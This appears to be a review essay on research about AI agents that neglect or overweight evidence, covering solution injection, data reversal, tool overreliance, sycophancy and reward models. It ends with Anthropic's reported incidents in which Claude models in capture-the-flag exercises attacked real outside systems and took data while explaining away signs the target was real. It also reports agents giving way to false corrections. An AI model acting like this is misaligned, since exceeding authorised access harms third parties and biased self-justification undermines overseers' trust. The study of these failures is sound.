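In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution to the task in the agent's environment, which ought to change the agent's plans. They call this method *solution injection*. They tested agents on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software projects) and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command listed in help text that the prompt told agents to read, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

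They measured two things separately. *Discovery* means that the solution appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and *interaction* means that one of the agent's commands referred to it, for instance to open or run the file. For k attempts at a task, they estimate the chance of at least one interaction from n runs, c of which interacted:

interaction@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

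where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If 3 of 10 runs interact, the estimate is 0.30 for one attempt and 0.92 for five. The table gives the rates for one attempt.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovered the solution | Interacted with it | Interactions per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
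| Terminal-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.54% | 0.53% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

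The prompt for the Terminal-Bench runs told agents to investigate every file they found before starting the task, so the rates should have been higher even for an agent with no curiosity. Yet in more than half of the runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the solution file, it never referred to the file.

### Tools, reasoning, prompts and training

Engländer and colleagues found that agents on SWE-Bench were less likely to use the solution when they had a file editor as well as a command line. Adding the editor lowered gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another, although the model discovered the solution file at least as often. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away instead of looking around.

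The editor also raised task success in every comparison, with and without planted solutions. The researchers conclude that settings that encourage agents to use what they find also improve ordinary performance, but this is true only of their prompts, not of the editor. Ordinary software projects contain no solution file, so it may be efficient for agents not to search for one there.

More reasoning increased interactions per discovery on two of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's rate was 18% at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, it stayed close to zero.

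Changing the prompt also raised the interaction rate. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the Terminal-Bench solution in 23.1% of runs, compared with 29.3% when the prompt told it to explore first and 37.1% when it had to investigate every file. The last prompt also gave the best single-attempt success rate on the unmodified benchmark, 44.5% against 40.0% for the basic prompt. Adding a message when the agent discovered the solution, asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant, raised interaction to 53.3%. An instruction to find and run the solution file raised it to 95.0%.

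To compare narrow and broad training, they fine-tuned Command A either on AppWorld tasks or on a broader set of command-line tasks. In AppWorld, the narrowly trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt than the broadly trained one (44.2% against 34.5%) but interacted with the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, the interaction rates were 26.9% and 41.5%. The narrowly trained model also interacted less on Terminal-Bench, but only because it discovered the solution less often; both models used the solution about 63% of the time once they had seen it. The evidence that narrow training makes a model less likely to use a solution it has seen therefore comes only from AppWorld.

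Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn this behaviour from demonstrations in which tool results nearly always fit the demonstrator's plan. An agent trained on them learns to fetch the information it expects, but rarely sees a result that calls for a new plan. Similarly, once the agent in the T-maze settled on a route, it no longer encountered situations in which the signal mattered. It isn't clear how to fix this, since three kinds of training examples designed to make agents respond to surprises all failed to raise interaction.

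### Would using the solution be cheating?

In these results, a low interaction rate could be a sign of good conduct. An agent may avoid using a file marked as the solution because copying from it would be cheating, and many developers would want the agent to avoid it.

To check for deliberate avoidance, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to classify what agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery, in runs where they never used the solution. It found no runs in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which an agent preferred its own approach. The reasoning never mentioned the solution in 50.0% to 99.6% of these runs, depending on the model and benchmark. This is only weak evidence against deliberate avoidance, because written reasoning can omit what drove a choice, and GLM-4.7 had no category for an agent that thought the solution was off limits.

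Renaming the file provides better evidence about whether scruples held the agent back. gpt-oss-120b interacted with the Terminal-Bench solution in 37.5% of runs when it was called README.md and in 37.1% when it was called solution.sh. If the agent had avoided the solution because using it seemed improper, the harmless name should have raised the rate.

This check doesn't cover AppWorld, where the neglect was greatest and the help text openly offered the answer. The 95% rate under explicit instructions is also inconclusive, because an instruction to run the file both gives permission and draws attention to it. A cleaner test would plant something that any honest worker would use, such as a note correcting a mistake in the task description.

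The result is also limited because the researchers tested only open models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. More reasoning raised interaction on two benchmarks, so the rates for leading models could be quite different. The researchers call current agents "open-loop sequence generators", which goes too far even for the models they tested. Those agents do use the results they ask for, so they are closed-loop for information they expect, though often open-loop for surprises.

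### Evidence withdrawn or reversed

Zhang and Li avoid the cheating objection because their agents were supposed to answer from the data. They also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Their null edits changed almost nothing, so the effects below come from withdrawing or reversing the evidence.

In one question, Zhang and Li asked which of four genes had identified endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a sample of human tendon. They deleted the right answer, PECAM1, from the data. Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it, as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this *noticing without acting*. In 35% of all withdrawal runs, the Claude agents stated that the data were not enough to answer the question, and in 84% of those cases they still gave the original answer. When the data pointed to a different answer, they gave that answer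 in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%.

| Model | Correct on original data | Said withdrawn data could not decide | Followed reversed data | Correct and responsive to both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 37% | 63% | 35% |

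Haiku, the least accurate model, was the most responsive. Part of its lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but did not say that evidence was missing. If only explicitly saying that evidence is missing counts as a response to withdrawal, every model scores between 17% and 28% in the last column.

Some of the failures after withdrawal occurred because the agents had to pick one of the listed options. When Zhang and Li added an insufficient-data option, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never when the data were intact. Their credit for the original answer after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. After a reversal, where the data did support an answer, the extra option reduced that credit only from 30% to 21%.

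In one reversal, Sonnet 5 found that the gene for the light-sensitive pigment of rod cells was most active in cone cells. It decided that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. The agents questioned data this way only when it contradicted the answer they expected. Claude models did something similar, with much more at stake, when they explained away signs that a target was real.

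Ordinary scoring rewards this behaviour. The benchmark gives full marks for the original answer whatever the data show. A language model judge that was shown the original answer gave only middling marks to runs that repeated it despite the reversed data, but still tended to prefer them. It scored runs that followed the data higher in only 12% of comparisons between the two. This rose to 83% after Zhang and Li told the judge to mark down answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support. Training agents on the ordinary scores would reward them for answering from memory instead of from the data.

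### Results that agents collect and never use

Such edits reveal when an agent neglects one decisive fact. Ríos-García and colleagues instead looked for neglected evidence in the ordinary work of AI scientists, which are agents that plan and run experiments. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times in eight domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and linked steps that depended on each other.

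In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent collected evidence that it never used. It never revised a hypothesis in 71% of runs, and contrary evidence led it to a new one in only 26%. Unused evidence was most common in routine workflows (82%) and least common in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%).

The 68% is the share of runs with at least one unused result, not an error rate, so longer runs are more likely to count. If an agent left 5% of its results unused at random, 64% of runs with 20 results would count, and 87% of runs with 40. This may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to make the most tool calls, had the highest rate (81%) even though it also revised hypotheses in response to contrary evidence most often (41%). Some results, such as confirmation that a file has been saved, need no further use. The labelling model also read each run in short overlapping stretches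 and was told to leave out uncertain links, so it could miss evidence that the agent used much later.

Another of their measures is closer to the fault. It is the share of runs in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised the hypothesis nor proposed an alternative. This share was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for gpt-oss-120b. That is still a lot of unresolved contradictions, but far fewer than a reader might infer from the 68% figure.

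The same agent can use evidence well at one step and badly at a later one. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave five agents a simulated particle detector and a false statement about which particles produce more early light. All five rejected the statement because their data contradicted it. One of them then chose a different way to tell the particles apart and defended it with claims that its own tables contradicted. There were too few runs to estimate how often this happens, but the case shows that an agent can pass one check for responsiveness and still disregard evidence elsewhere in the run.

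### Memories and files that agents have but do not use

An agent may also fail to use something it learned in an earlier session. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks such as paying a refund whose amount the customer had agreed to earlier and later changed. One memory system searched past sessions for relevant passages and put them in the agent's context. On the tasks with changed facts, the latest value was in the context in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra call the share of cases where it did not, 45%, the *ignore rate*.

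The name is somewhat misleading because the search often returned the old value alongside the new one, with nothing to show which was more recent. Some agents were therefore choosing between two pieces of evidence rather than ignoring one. Systems that overwrote old values largely avoided the problem, succeeding on 70% to 100% of these tasks across three models and three domains, compared with 30% to 95% for the search-based system. The automatic check also missed some uses of a memory. A human reviewer disagreed with it on 7 of 100 cases, and the agent had used the value in all seven.

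Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes failed for another reason. It correctly quoted the refund amount it remembered, but asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying because it could find no authorisation beyond its own earlier messages. This is the kind of principled refusal assumed in the cheating objection, and here the agent gave its reason.

Which copy of the same evidence an agent reads can also matter. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator that delivered its report as a file. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually answered from a file they had set up themselves, which gave the same result to more decimal places. They often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source almost eliminated the skipping.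 Agents that saw the right value then gave the right answer 99% of the time.

### Too much trust in tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) show why it would be dangerous to correct agents' neglect of evidence by simply making them defer more to observations. They altered the results of three tools to include plausible errors and measured how often 14 models repeated the errors in their final answers, with a separate measurement for questions that a model usually got right without the tool.

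| Tool | Adopted the error | Adopted it on questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another language model summarising documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor doing arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the errors in a smaller search test.

Trusting a tool over one's own answer is often sensible. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right by itself, a calculator gets 99% right, and their errors are independent. The probability that only the calculator is right is 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099, and the probability that only the model is right is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore 11 times as likely to be the calculator. An agent that has learned this will seem too trusting in a test where every tool result is wrong.

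The agents' failure to warn users is harder to excuse. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong sum, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% and 96% of the time, and that reasoning often contained the correct value. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted an error from search or code warned the user. The agents again noticed a problem without acting on it, but here they followed the observation instead of their own knowledge.

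The two sets of experiments measure much the same behaviour but score it in opposite ways. Zhang and Li falsified data and counted an agent as responsive if it followed the false data, while Yang and colleagues falsified tool results and counted an agent as over-reliant if it followed them. Claude Sonnet 5 was tested in both sets and followed the false evidence about half the time in each. An agent that always believed its inputs would get the best possible score on the reversed data and the worst possible score with the corrupted tools. Neither test alone can show that an agent weighs evidence badly, because that requires varying the reliability of the evidence and finding that the agent's trust does not vary with it.

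Yang and colleagues varied how plausible false tool results were, how reliable they were labeled, and where they came from. Agents were sensitive to plausibility, adopting only 12.6% of search errors when the false answer was unrelated to the question, such as the number 11 as the name of Germany's chancellor. Labels had little effect. When the same false search results were marked as either high or low in reliability, and agents were told to take the label into account, six models adopted 74.9% of the errors marked high and 70.3% of those marked low. For arithmetic, the source mattered far more than it should have. The six models adopted 40.2% of wrong sums from the code executor but only 1.8% when a user supplied the same outputs, although the two conditions also differed in whether agents could call the tool.

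Agents therefore weigh evidence poorly, sometimes giving an observation too little influence and sometimes too much. Making an agent trust all its observations less reduces the second error but increases the first. A prompt that told agents to compare search results with what they already knew cut the share of errors they adopted from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also cut their accuracy when the results were correct from 94.2% to 90.9%. A prompt that told them to check conflicting results with further tool calls left that accuracy unchanged, but they still adopted 70.0% of the errors.

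## Sycophancy: following the user instead of the evidence

*Sycophancy* is fitting an answer to what the user seems to want or believe, at the expense of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user reveals a belief, preference or self-image, the response moves towards it, and the response is less honest or less well reasoned as a result. Agreeing with a user because the evidence supports them is not sycophantic.

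A sycophantic model changes its answer when the user's stance changes, so it is not open-loop overall. It follows that stance and neglects the evidence in its context. Since users are often right, the stance can also work as a shortcut to the correct answer.

### Crossing the evidence with the user's stance

A tester can measure both kinds of dependence at once by crossing two versions of the evidence with two user stances. Suppose a user uploads the results of a drug trial and asks whether the drug works. The results show that the drug either works or doesn't, and the user either believes in it or doubts it. The table gives invented figures for how often four models answer that the drug works.

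| Model | Drug works, user believes | Drug works, user doubts | Drug fails, user believes | Drug fails, user doubts | Evidence effect | Stance effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 95% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 85 | 5 |
| Sycophantic | 95% | 35% | 75% | 15% | 20 | 60 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers yes | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

The evidence effect is the average change when the results change and the stance stays fixed. For the sycophantic model, it is ½[(95 − 75) + (35 − 15)] = 20 points. The stance effect is the average change when the stance changes and the results stay fixed. For the same model, it is ½[(95 − 35) + (75 − 15)] = 60 points.

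The model that always answers yes resembles one that praises all work regardless of quality. People call that praise sycophantic too, but neither model's answers depend on the user's opinion or the evidence, and the model that always answers yes contradicts the user who doubts the drug. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also separates praise from agreement with a false claim, such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5.

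A model that can't interpret the results may follow the user because it has no other basis for an answer. It would then show a large stance effect and no evidence effect, just like an extreme sycophant. The tester should therefore also present both sets of results without any stated opinion. If the model is right 90% of the time in those trials, it can interpret the results but follows the user's opinion instead when one is given.

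In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) added relevant evidence, pressure from someone such as a manager or customer, both, or neither to 36 scenarios. They replaced missing pressure with neutral text, and missing evidence with a cue that favored the same conclusion but gave no relevant information. They scored each effect from −1 to 1, where positive values mean movement towards the favored conclusion. When the models had to support or oppose a proposition, the evidence effect was 0.35 and the pressure effect 0.12 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.20 and 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen had to recommend an action, the evidence effect was −0.04 and the pressure effect 0.18. This reversal is fragile, because evidence outweighed pressure for recommendations too in another comparison on the same scenarios.

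A small average stance effect can also hide large movements in opposite directions. An instruction to resist pressure lowered Gemma3-12B's net movement towards the requested conclusion by 9 points on a 100-point probability scale, but raised its total movement in either direction by 7 points. Some answers now moved away from the requested conclusion, so they still depended on the pressure.

The effect of a user's framing can depend on the evidence. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model four sets of study results with four different instructions, 30 times each. When told to be brutally critical, the model drew the wrong conclusion about a genuine effect in 97% of reports, compared with none under a neutral instruction. It never did so for results that failed a check for a confounding factor. When asked for the strongest positive case from a study too small to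 settle anything, it was wrong every time, mostly because it said too confidently that there was no effect. Most of these errors were not sycophantic, because they moved away from the user's view rather than towards it.

### How reward training can favor agreement

After a language model's initial training, developers often have people compare pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the models trained on their comparisons sometimes favored agreeable answers over correct ones. *PARROT* (2025) reports their estimate, from about 15,000 comparisons, that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%.

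Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a bias. In the idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · e^(β r(x,y))

where π_base is the model before reward training, r is the reward and β is the optimization pressure. Suppose the model initially endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and every such answer scores one point more than a correction. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by e^β, so agreement rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward at β = 2 would raise agreement to just 7%. A biased reward therefore does most damage where the model was already unsure.

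To see how often real rewards have this bias, the researchers had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them for each question that came with a false user belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than it had been before reward training. But reward training does not necessarily increase sycophancy everywhere, since the reward favored correction on most questions.

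### Reward models that underweight context

Reward training could produce this neglect even if the people comparing answers cared about evidence. Suppose they would give an answer two points for matching a supplied document and one for agreeing with the user, but the reward model gives only 0.2 points for matching the document and still gives one for agreement. When the document and the user conflict, the people would prefer the answer that follows the document, but the reward model scores the answer that agrees with the user 0.8 points higher. Training on that reward teaches the model to disregard the document in these cases.

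Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that existing preference models benefited from added context but often failed to take full account of it. They built a dataset in which the better of two answers becomes the worse one when the context changes, so a preference model that ignores the context gets exactly half the comparisons right. After training on such examples, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on their tests, which suggests that training can correct at least part of this weakness.

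The problem persisted in 2026. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on sets of four answers, each the best response to a different prompt. A reward model that ignored the prompts would rank the four answers the same way every time, getting 50% of the pairs right and picking the best answer 25% of the time. The highest scores were 70% on pairs and 49% on picking the best answer. Reward models also respond to irrelevant details. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a case in which adding a warning to a correct answer and a reassurance to an incorrect one reversed the model's preference.

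These tests make it plausible that reward models lead to sycophancy, but don't establish it. The added context mostly described what kind of answer would suit the user, such as a formal explanation or one for teenagers, and rarely supplied evidence against the user's beliefs, so to some extent the reward models were underweighting the user's own wishes. A more direct test would change a document so that the other answer becomes correct and check whether the reward changes with it.

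### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

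The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the other changes included how the model used memory and recent data, OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings.

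Standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The user trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become part of the reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please users. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called that decision wrong.

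### When documents, images or system messages contradict the user

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on 770 claims from US climate assessments. For each claim, the models chose which of four confidence levels the assessments' experts had assigned. Given only the claim and a neutral prompt, Mistral-7B was right 52.9% of the time. When the user said that leading climate scientists favored a different level, its accuracy fell to 4.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

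Supplying the underlying evidence raised the share of cases in which Mistral chose the right level under that pressure to 38.1%, and adding the experts' explanation of their confidence raised it to 58.6%. But adding a description of research gaps made models in the Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families more likely to follow the user, so an honest account of uncertainty can make a model more likely to accept a false claim.

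Sycophancy also occurs when the evidence is an image. Rabby (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, had users dispute models' moral judgments of pictures without offering anything new. Average sycophancy was 33.5% to 42.9% in open models and 7.3% to 16.4% in proprietary ones. Models abandoned right judgments substantially more often than they corrected wrong ones. The user's belief may also affect how a model describes the picture, which *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) lists as a sign of sycophantic reasoning.

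Figures like these depend heavily on how researchers classify the answers. An early version of *To See or To Please* (2026), which used blank images, reported visual sycophancy in 75.9% of cases. A revision lowered this to 28.1% by excluding cases in which the model refused to answer.

Agents that take actions can resist user pressure much better than models that only answer questions. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five never made the change without that confirmation, in 960 conversations each, however the user pressed. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned correct answers to ordinary questions in 96% to 100% of conversations under pressure. The agents may have held firm because the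 support policy specified exactly what evidence they needed.

The smallest model, Ministral 3B, did make unauthorised changes, mainly when the user claimed authority. This tactic succeeded in 36% of the conversations where it was used. False complaints about finished work may be harder to resist than requests that a policy forbids. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes agents that complete work correctly, then damage it after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake.

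### How far an answer should move

A user's statement is itself evidence, so some deference is rational. Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

odds after = odds before × P(user makes the claim | it is true) ÷ P(user makes the claim | it is false)

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions answers no. If their errors are independent, the odds of "no" rise from 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 to 0.25 × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.58, a probability of 37%. The model should become less sure but keep its answer. It should switch only if the user's reliability exceeds its own 80% confidence. If the question is whether the user takes a particular medicine, and users get that right 99% of the time, the probability of "no" rises to 96% and the model should defer.

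*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated probabilities when a named third party held an opinion and when the user held the same one. The two opinions should have the same effect unless there is reason to think the user is better informed. The user's opinion moved every model's probabilities further. The extra effect was small in the strongest models tested and large in the weakest. It would take a probability of 50% to about 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 76% in Llama-3.2-1B.

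They also measured how far each model strayed from the probability that Bayes' rule gives. When a model had already moved too far and the user pushed it further, its error necessarily rose. Their benchmark also leaves out the user's opinion, which amounts to assuming that the opinion is worthless as evidence. The comparison with a third party is therefore the better sign of excessive deference.

Mistral's errors on the climate claims also look excessive. The question was what the assessment's own experts had concluded, and the prompt included their explanation, so a report of what other scientists thought should have had little effect on its answers. Llama 3.3 70B's concessions are hard to justify too. Basta and colleagues used only questions that a model answered the same way every time, yet Llama almost always gave way, whether the user was right or wrong. That would be justified under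 Bayes' rule only if an anonymous user were nearly always more reliable than the model.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophantic errors come more from giving too much weight to information in the context than from seeking approval. They added false claims to multiple-choice questions and attributed the claims to different sources. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, followed experts, reference works and tool results far more often than they followed users. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer. The models followed a source more often when its stated track record was better, as Bayes' rule requires. But an unsupported claim influenced them more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

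The models also deferred about as much when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad take this as evidence against approval-seeking. However, the test resembles outcome devaluation, since it removes the benefit of pleasing the user and checks whether behaviour changes. A model that had learned from approval to agree out of habit would also defer about equally in both cases.

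### Ignoring a user who is right

A model can avoid sycophancy altogether by never changing its mind, but then nobody can correct it. Basta and colleagues therefore applied the same pressure when the user was right and when the user was wrong. They measured how well each model told the two apart:

d′ = z(share of concessions when the user is right) − z(share when the user is wrong)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that concedes 95% of the time to users who are right and 80% to users who are wrong has a d′ of 0.8. One that concedes 60% and 20% of the time has a d′ of 1.1, so it discriminates better although it rejects more valid corrections.

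The two GPT-6 models had the best scores, between 1.5 and 1.8, and conceded to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. They also accepted fewer valid corrections than the other models, all of which accepted at least 79%. DeepSeek and the Ministral models scored below 0.9. When the user cited a textbook that the model could not check, five of the seven models conceded more readily and four became worse at telling valid corrections from wrong ones. Stronger wording had little effect overall, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to concede. These scores are specific to the questions used, since the questions a model got right necessarily differed from those it got wrong.

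Telling models to change an answer only for good reasons mostly made them change their answers less often, whether the user was right or wrong. When the user claimed authority, the instruction cut how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave in less often to both right and wrong users and became no better at telling them apart.

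Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so a model that accepted all the correct ones and no others would have adopted 50%. A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus far ahead, even though it rejected many correct suggestions. When a suggestion came from a source described as credible, Opus still adopted only 27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

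The same parts of a network may support both sycophancy and the acceptance of reliable corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 weights in each of two open models and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy and changed general performance little, but it also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When they repeated the selection using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same.

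Training can also shift deference from one source to another. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on whichever of its own probability estimates best fit Bayes' rule. The extra effect of an opinion when it came from the user rather than a third party, measured as a change in log odds, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the user's opinion still moved the model about two thirds as far as before.

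## Claude models that explained away signs of a real target

In several security tests disclosed in 2026, models gave too much weight to a conclusion of their own, much as a sycophantic model gives the user's opinion more weight than the evidence. The testers had told the models they had no internet access. When the models reached the real internet anyway, some described it as a simulation and kept doing so as contrary evidence accumulated.

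Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four such incidents involving its Claude models. In each, a model was attempting a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the player must find a piece of secret information (the flag) on a target machine. A configuration error had left the internet accessible. In all four, the model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and in some it also took or altered data.

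The incidents occurred in seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each. Four runs used Claude Opus 4.7, and one each used Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and an unnamed internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, which had relied only on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions.

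### The same evidence in and out of context

To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, Anthropic showed the tool outputs from its run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly described what it saw as real for about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation for 72%, and didn't address the question for 27%.

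This comparison exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question about whether the target was real, while the acting model didn't have to mention it. The copies also hadn't read the prompt, which said that the model had no internet access. A model that has just read that should need more evidence to conclude that the target is real.

But a limited amount of evidence should be enough to change the model's mind. Suppose it starts out 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulated one. Seven independent outputs would multiply the odds of the real internet by 128, making it slightly more likely than a simulation. The outputs in the run were not independent, since a single very faithful replica would explain all of them. But with such a replica, a realistic output isn't evidence either way, and Mythos 5 sometimes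 treated realism as evidence for a simulation. After finding a number of real internet domains, it concluded that the simulation was "very elaborate".

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, around action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The share was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model carried out the plan, around action 1,400. Twice during the run, the software replaced the long transcript with a summary to save space. The share jumped to about 40% after the second replacement, which might suggest that something in the old transcript had been keeping it low, but it had fallen after the first.

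When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when challenged, without any new evidence.

Even a 5% chance that the target was real should have been enough to stop the model. Suppose finding the flag is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and attacking a real outsider is worth −L. Continuing is then worth 0.95 − 0.05L on average, which is positive only if L is below 19, and few people would put the harm of breaking into a stranger's system that low.

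### Adding signs that the target was real

Anthropic then edited the transcript and let the model continue, much as Zhang and Li had reversed the evidence in their data files. Some edits made it clearer that the model had reached real systems, for example by adding genuine-looking certificate details, while others pointed to a simulation. The table gives approximate results at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan.

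| Signs added to the transcript | Model said the target might be real | Model acted outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |

At an earlier point, when the model was still exploring its surroundings, it acted out of scope more often, at a rate of 74% to 89%, but the edits again made no significant difference.

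Mythos 5 therefore noticed and mentioned the added signs, but its actions hardly depended on them. Zhang and Li saw a similar pattern of noticing without acting in data analysis. The jump to 88% overstates how far the model changed its mind, however, because the edits mostly led it to mention a possibility that it then dismissed. In a follow-up that pooled both points, the researchers asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of cases after signs of a real system, 10% with no added signs and 3% after signs of a simulation, with wide error ranges.

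A stronger edit did change the model's behaviour. The researchers added one line to a tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The share of runs where the model pursued its plan by the original route dropped to 0%, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Mythos 5 was thus not open-loop about whether its target was real. It responded when someone told it outright that the target was real, but not when it had to infer this from certificates and other signs. This matters outside the laboratory because real systems seldom carry a notice that they are not part of an exercise.

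### The momentum effect

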